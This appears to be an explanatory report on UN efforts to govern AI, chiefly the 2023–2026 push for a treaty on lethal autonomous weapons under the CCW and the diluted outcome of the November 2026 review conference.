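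Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. A firm with thousands of engineers can meet demanding testing requirements much more easily than a new competitor.

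The concern about rival countries is harder to answer. If the United States slowed its companies down and China only appeared to do the same, China could take the lead with no gain in safety. Guterres's warning about isolated pauses rests on similar reasoning. He concluded that everyone should show restraint together, but that requires a way to check compliance. A framework that is neither a treaty nor regulation would not provide one, so an American official could reasonably object that Guterres was asking countries to trust each other before they could verify compliance.

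The objection is much weaker against what states have actually created. The Panel summarises research and the Dialogue hosts discussions, so neither can slow an American company or hand authority to China. Lovelace's charge of overreach makes more sense as a worry about the future, since scientific reports can build pressure for rules, as the climate panel's have done. If Washington stays outside and other countries agree on common tests, American companies may have to pass those tests to sell abroad, even though their government will have had little influence over them.

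Some governments are already moving in that direction without the UN. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. He said companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access. Norway and Finland had issued a separate call for control of the most advanced models, which 32 states and the European Commission signed. If enough large economies made market access conditional on such principles, companies would have a commercial reason to comply, which a General Assembly resolution cannot give them.

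### China's position

China has consistently supported a leading role for the UN. In October 2023, President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI and for equal rights for all countries to develop the technology. Guterres (2026), in *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, praised the initiative at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He also said during his visit, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies", which applies to China as much as to the United States.

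China has so far given up very little by offering this support. Voting for a panel without powers pleases developing countries and makes the United States look isolated. A proposal to let independent evaluators into Chinese laboratories would be a harder test, given China's insistence on national control in the 2023 debate.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with its headquarters probably in Shanghai, and Xi promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November. It was still only a proposal at the end of 2025. China presented it mainly as a way to share AI technology and expertise with developing countries and to coordinate rules and standards. Its work would be closer to the IAEA's original task of spreading the benefits of nuclear technology than to the IAEA's inspections. It could also compete with the UN for the attention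 of the governments that attended the Dialogue in Geneva.

### The succession

Nobody had been chosen to succeed Guterres by 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before the end of his term. The Security Council has to recommend a successor, but none of the eight candidates won its tenth informal ballot on 30 November, according to Global Times' *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026).

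Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, came first with eleven votes in favour and four against, but two of the four were from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight in favour and five against, only one of them from a permanent member. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, trailed with seven in favour and eight against (ABC News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026). Some diplomats expect a senior UN official to act as caretaker if the deadlock continues into January. The UN Charter does not cover this situation (Massoud, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*, 2026).

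Guterres said in Barbados that he would advise his successor that properly controlling AI was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world". Of the leading candidates to succeed him, Grynspan has the clearest record on AI. When her organisation published a report on AI and development in April 2025, she called for stronger international cooperation to create a global AI framework. This is close to what Guterres now wants, though she emphasised fair access for poorer countries rather than catastrophic risk.

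Two other candidates mentioned AI only briefly when they presented their plans to the General Assembly in August. Olara Otunnu of Uganda promised to harness AI's opportunities, and Ivonne A-Baki of Ecuador promised to safeguard human dignity in the age of AI, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026).

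## The call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026

Guterres asked for a legal ban on autonomous weapons almost five years before he spoke in favour of an AI agency. In his September 2018 address to the General Assembly, he called the prospect of machines with the discretion and power to take human life "morally repugnant". He warned that such weapons could start new arms races and make it harder to keep a conflict from escalating. That November, at a technology conference in Lisbon, he also called them "politically unacceptable" and said that international law should ban them. *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped* (Hale, 2026) reports that he used the words "morally repugnant" again in July 2026.

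### The request of 2023

Guterres first set a deadline for the treaty in July 2023. In the *New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief published two days after his speech to the Security Council, he asked states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. It would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons "that function without human control or oversight" and that "cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law", which protects civilians and limits how armies fight. It would regulate all other autonomous weapons.

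He joined the two conditions for a ban with "and". Read strictly, this wording is narrower than what he said in Lisbon, because a government could keep an unsupervised weapon if it showed that the weapon could be used lawfully.

The brief also makes three broader recommendations on AI, none of which calls for a treaty. Guterres asked governments to write national strategies for using AI responsibly, develop international norms for military AI, and agree on a global framework for overseeing AI in counter-terrorism.

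On 5 October 2023, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), jointly asked world leaders to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. They called the targeting of humans by autonomous machines a moral line that nobody should cross.

Most supporters of a treaty want the same combination of prohibitions and restrictions. They would prohibit, for example, a drone that kept learning after launch, so that its operators could not predict what it would attack. Restrictions would apply to weapons such as a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. A navy could keep the gun, but might have to use it only against objects, in a limited area and for a limited time, with a sailor ready to switch it off.

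### The consensus rule

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols deal with particular dangers such as landmines and incendiary weapons. In 1995 the parties banned blinding lasers before any army had deployed them, which gives supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty a precedent for acting early. The parties have not banned another type of weapon since.

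They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision by objecting. Russia, for example, can stop the others from writing a protocol that it would never have to join. Defenders of the rule usually argue that it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations, and that a text those powers have accepted is more likely to affect how they fight.

The CCW's parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In November 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records. Under this wording, the experts could draft rules without deciding whether the rules would be legally binding.

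### Votes in New York and a text in Geneva

No country has a veto in the General Assembly, and support there has been overwhelming. According to UN voting records, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4 (Belarus, India, Mali and Russia), with 11 abstentions. In it, the Assembly affirmed that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and asked Guterres to collect governments' views.

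Guterres published states' views on autonomous weapons in the summer of 2024. In his own conclusions he warned that "time is running out" for preventive action and repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. That December the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold informal consultations in New York. These took place over two days in May 2025 and produced no draft treaty. A third resolution passed in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which had voted for the first two, voted against it.

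The experts in Geneva, chaired by the Netherlands, had been revising a draft since 2024. On 25 August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their joint appeal and called the experts' work "an ideal basis" for negotiations. By 4 September, Automated Decision Research had counted 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 70 of them parties to the CCW.

Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the United States and Russia then proposed late changes and deletions. Diplomats told her that Washington had formally approached at least six governments to win support for its position. On 5 September all 128 parties agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal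 rules on AI weapons*, describes the report as heavily watered down. He campaigns for a treaty, but the changes he criticizes do make the figure of 76 a problem, because those states had endorsed earlier versions.

In October 2026, 163 countries in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, voted for a new resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*.

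Those 163 votes were for a non-binding resolution, so they don't show that 163 governments want a binding treaty. Britain, Japan and South Korea were not among the five opponents, yet diplomats named all three as resisting binding rules in Geneva a month later. A better measure of support for a treaty is the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which the campaign published halfway through the November conference. Automated Decision Research counts 130, but that includes every state that has expressed general support for a binding instrument since its monitoring began.

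### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, with the experts' mandate about to expire. In a video message, Guterres called on delegates "to move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument" with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", and to prevent the spread of "these merciless weapons". In 2023 he had called for states to conclude a treaty by 2026. With six weeks of the year left, that was no longer possible, so he made the smaller request that they start negotiating one.

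Russia blocked the conference's agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the dispute concerned the European Union's right to speak. The parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Diplomats met informally all week instead, which avoided Russia's objection to the agenda, but they still needed consensus at the end.

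Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). About a dozen states supported that deadline. A clear majority backed a slower plan for a binding protocol by 2028.

The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to press reports cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Other governments sought a compromise. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Europe was therefore less united behind Guterres's request than the General Assembly votes had suggested.

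Løvold followed the changes to the majority's proposal during the last two days:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | All the main terms in square brackets, the sign of disagreement, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
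| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that delegates would presume to be a protocol, then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
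| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's objections explain the last change. Its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Negotiating an instrument suggests that governments intend to reach an agreement, whereas elaborating one can mean only working on a draft. Russia also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", although the full title of the CCW contains the words "Prohibitions or Restrictions". Without the phrase Russia opposed, states have not promised that the instrument will forbid anything.

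Treaty supporters had already given up their most important demand, that the result be binding, during Friday night in an attempt to win over both Russia and the United States. The 2:00 text still contained "negotiate" but no longer required a binding result. The Russian veto was therefore only part of the reason for the outcome.

Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria were among the countries that softened their positions in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with nothing. Brazil's disarmament ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had publicly made the same argument on Friday, saying, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

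Negotiators announced the agreement at about 4:30 on Saturday morning. Government experts will work on the instrument for two more years and report back in 2028. They may propose binding rules, optional ones or a mixture, but any party can still block the result.

### The case against a treaty, and the replies

The American government mainly argues that existing humanitarian law is enough. That law already applies to every weapon. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, must not attack if they expect excessive harm to civilians, and must take precautions to reduce that harm. If an army cannot use an autonomous weapon within those limits, using it is already illegal. Russia, India and Turkey support the American position, according to Le Poidevin. American diplomats have also argued in CCW meetings that autonomy can make attacks more accurate, in which case a badly drafted ban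 would lead to more civilian deaths.

The ICRC agrees that existing law applies but does not think it settles how much control a human must keep. The rules require judgements that depend on the situation, such as whether a wounded soldier is still fighting. A commander who does not know when, where or what a weapon will strike cannot make those judgements before launching it. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the conference, the ICRC warned states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

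The ban on blinding lasers also counts against the American argument. Humanitarian law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but states still found it useful to ban one by name, since a general principle leaves each army to judge its own weapons. Accuracy is a better reason to write the prohibitions narrowly than to have none, because armies could still use any restricted weapon they could control.

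Opponents have also said for years that nobody can regulate a weapon without first agreeing what it is, and proposed definitions do differ widely. In 2018 China proposed that an autonomous weapon should count as unacceptable only if it had all five of a list of features, including that nobody could stop it once it was launched and that it could learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so armies would give up little if it were banned. The ICRC's much broader definition covers any weapon that selects targets and applies force without human intervention, which includes some air defences that have been in service for decades.

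The definition is broad enough to cover missile defence, which nobody is seriously proposing to ban, so the split between prohibitions and restrictions is necessary. The objection has been much weaker since September 2026, when all 128 parties agreed on a definition. They still dispute which of the weapons it covers should be illegal.

Military advantage is probably the real obstacle to a treaty. Autonomous weapons can react faster than people, and a drone that finds its own target can keep attacking after an enemy has jammed its radio link. In October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has called drones the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation and said they caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine. Human pilots still steer many of those drones, so this is weaker evidence for autonomy than it may seem. But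 it explains why a government would hesitate to give up autonomous weapons when a rival might secretly develop them. A software update can make a remotely controlled drone autonomous, and an inspector might not notice the change.

Supporters of a treaty answer that the advantage will not last. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, warned before the conference that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). He wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that their users cannot understand, predict, explain and control. Militias could eventually use cheap copies against the armies that lead now. A treaty would not bind the militias directly, though it could oblige its members to stop supplying them.

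The supporters have a less complete answer on cheating. Many rules of war also have no inspectors and are enforced, if at all, by investigating attacks afterwards. This would work in a clear case, such as when a machine killed people in a place where its owner had no operators. It would often fail if an army claimed that a soldier had approved the strike.

### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

Some campaigners have given up on the CCW. Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies. In its *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he urged frustrated states "to take the issue elsewhere". Løvold agrees. Rauf expects the states most committed to binding rules to consider doing so if the next two years of work produce nothing.

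Governments have negotiated weapons treaties outside the CCW before. When talks there failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel landmines, Canada invited willing governments to write one, and they signed it in 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, and governments adopted that treaty in 2008. The General Assembly could also adopt a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after three countries had blocked consensus.

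A treaty made this way could contain strong prohibitions, and Russia and the United States could not stop it, but it would not bind them. China, Russia and the United States never joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaties. Supporters reply that those treaties still made the weapons disreputable and reduced the trade in them. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, which suggests that members may abandon a ban when they feel threatened.

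Autonomous weapons would be a harder case than landmines, which armies could give up without changing how they planned to fight. Several large powers are now reorganising their forces around autonomy. A treaty without those powers would mostly bind countries that were unlikely to build the most advanced systems, though it could still cut off some exports and components and give courts and voters a standard to apply. The great powers might accept a text within the CCW, but so far they have done so only after removing whatever would have constrained them. Which route is better depends on whether Russia and the United States would ever agree to a prohibition, and neither showed any sign of it in November.

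For now, most governments have chosen to wait for the experts. Leaving immediately would also have been awkward for countries that had just joined the consensus.

### Progress or failure

The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, presented the result as progress. He said that the 128 parties had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" and that the work should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it allows with limits, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). This is some progress from the 2023 mandate, since the experts now have to write the instrument rather than elements of a possible one.

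Campaigners and humanitarian groups were disappointed by the decision. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said it did not provide the urgent action needed while the technology was "racing ahead". Stop Killer Robots complained that it did not set out a clear path to a binding instrument, and the ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, expressed regret. Tegmark called the decision "an empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years.

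By Guterres's own standard, the campaigners are closer to the truth. He had asked for a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and states have not yet agreed to negotiate one. The move from elements to an instrument would matter if the experts produced binding prohibitions, but governments could also spend two years writing the optional guidelines the United States wanted.

Guterres returned to the subject in the Security Council on 24 November, three days after the conference ended. "Killer robots must have no place in our future," he said, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). He described current wars as testing grounds for AI-enabled targeting and warned that armed groups as well as states could now obtain this technology. He also said that only humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that nobody should use AI as an "alibi" to escape accountability. Xinhua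 reported that he again asked states to urgently start negotiating a binding instrument.
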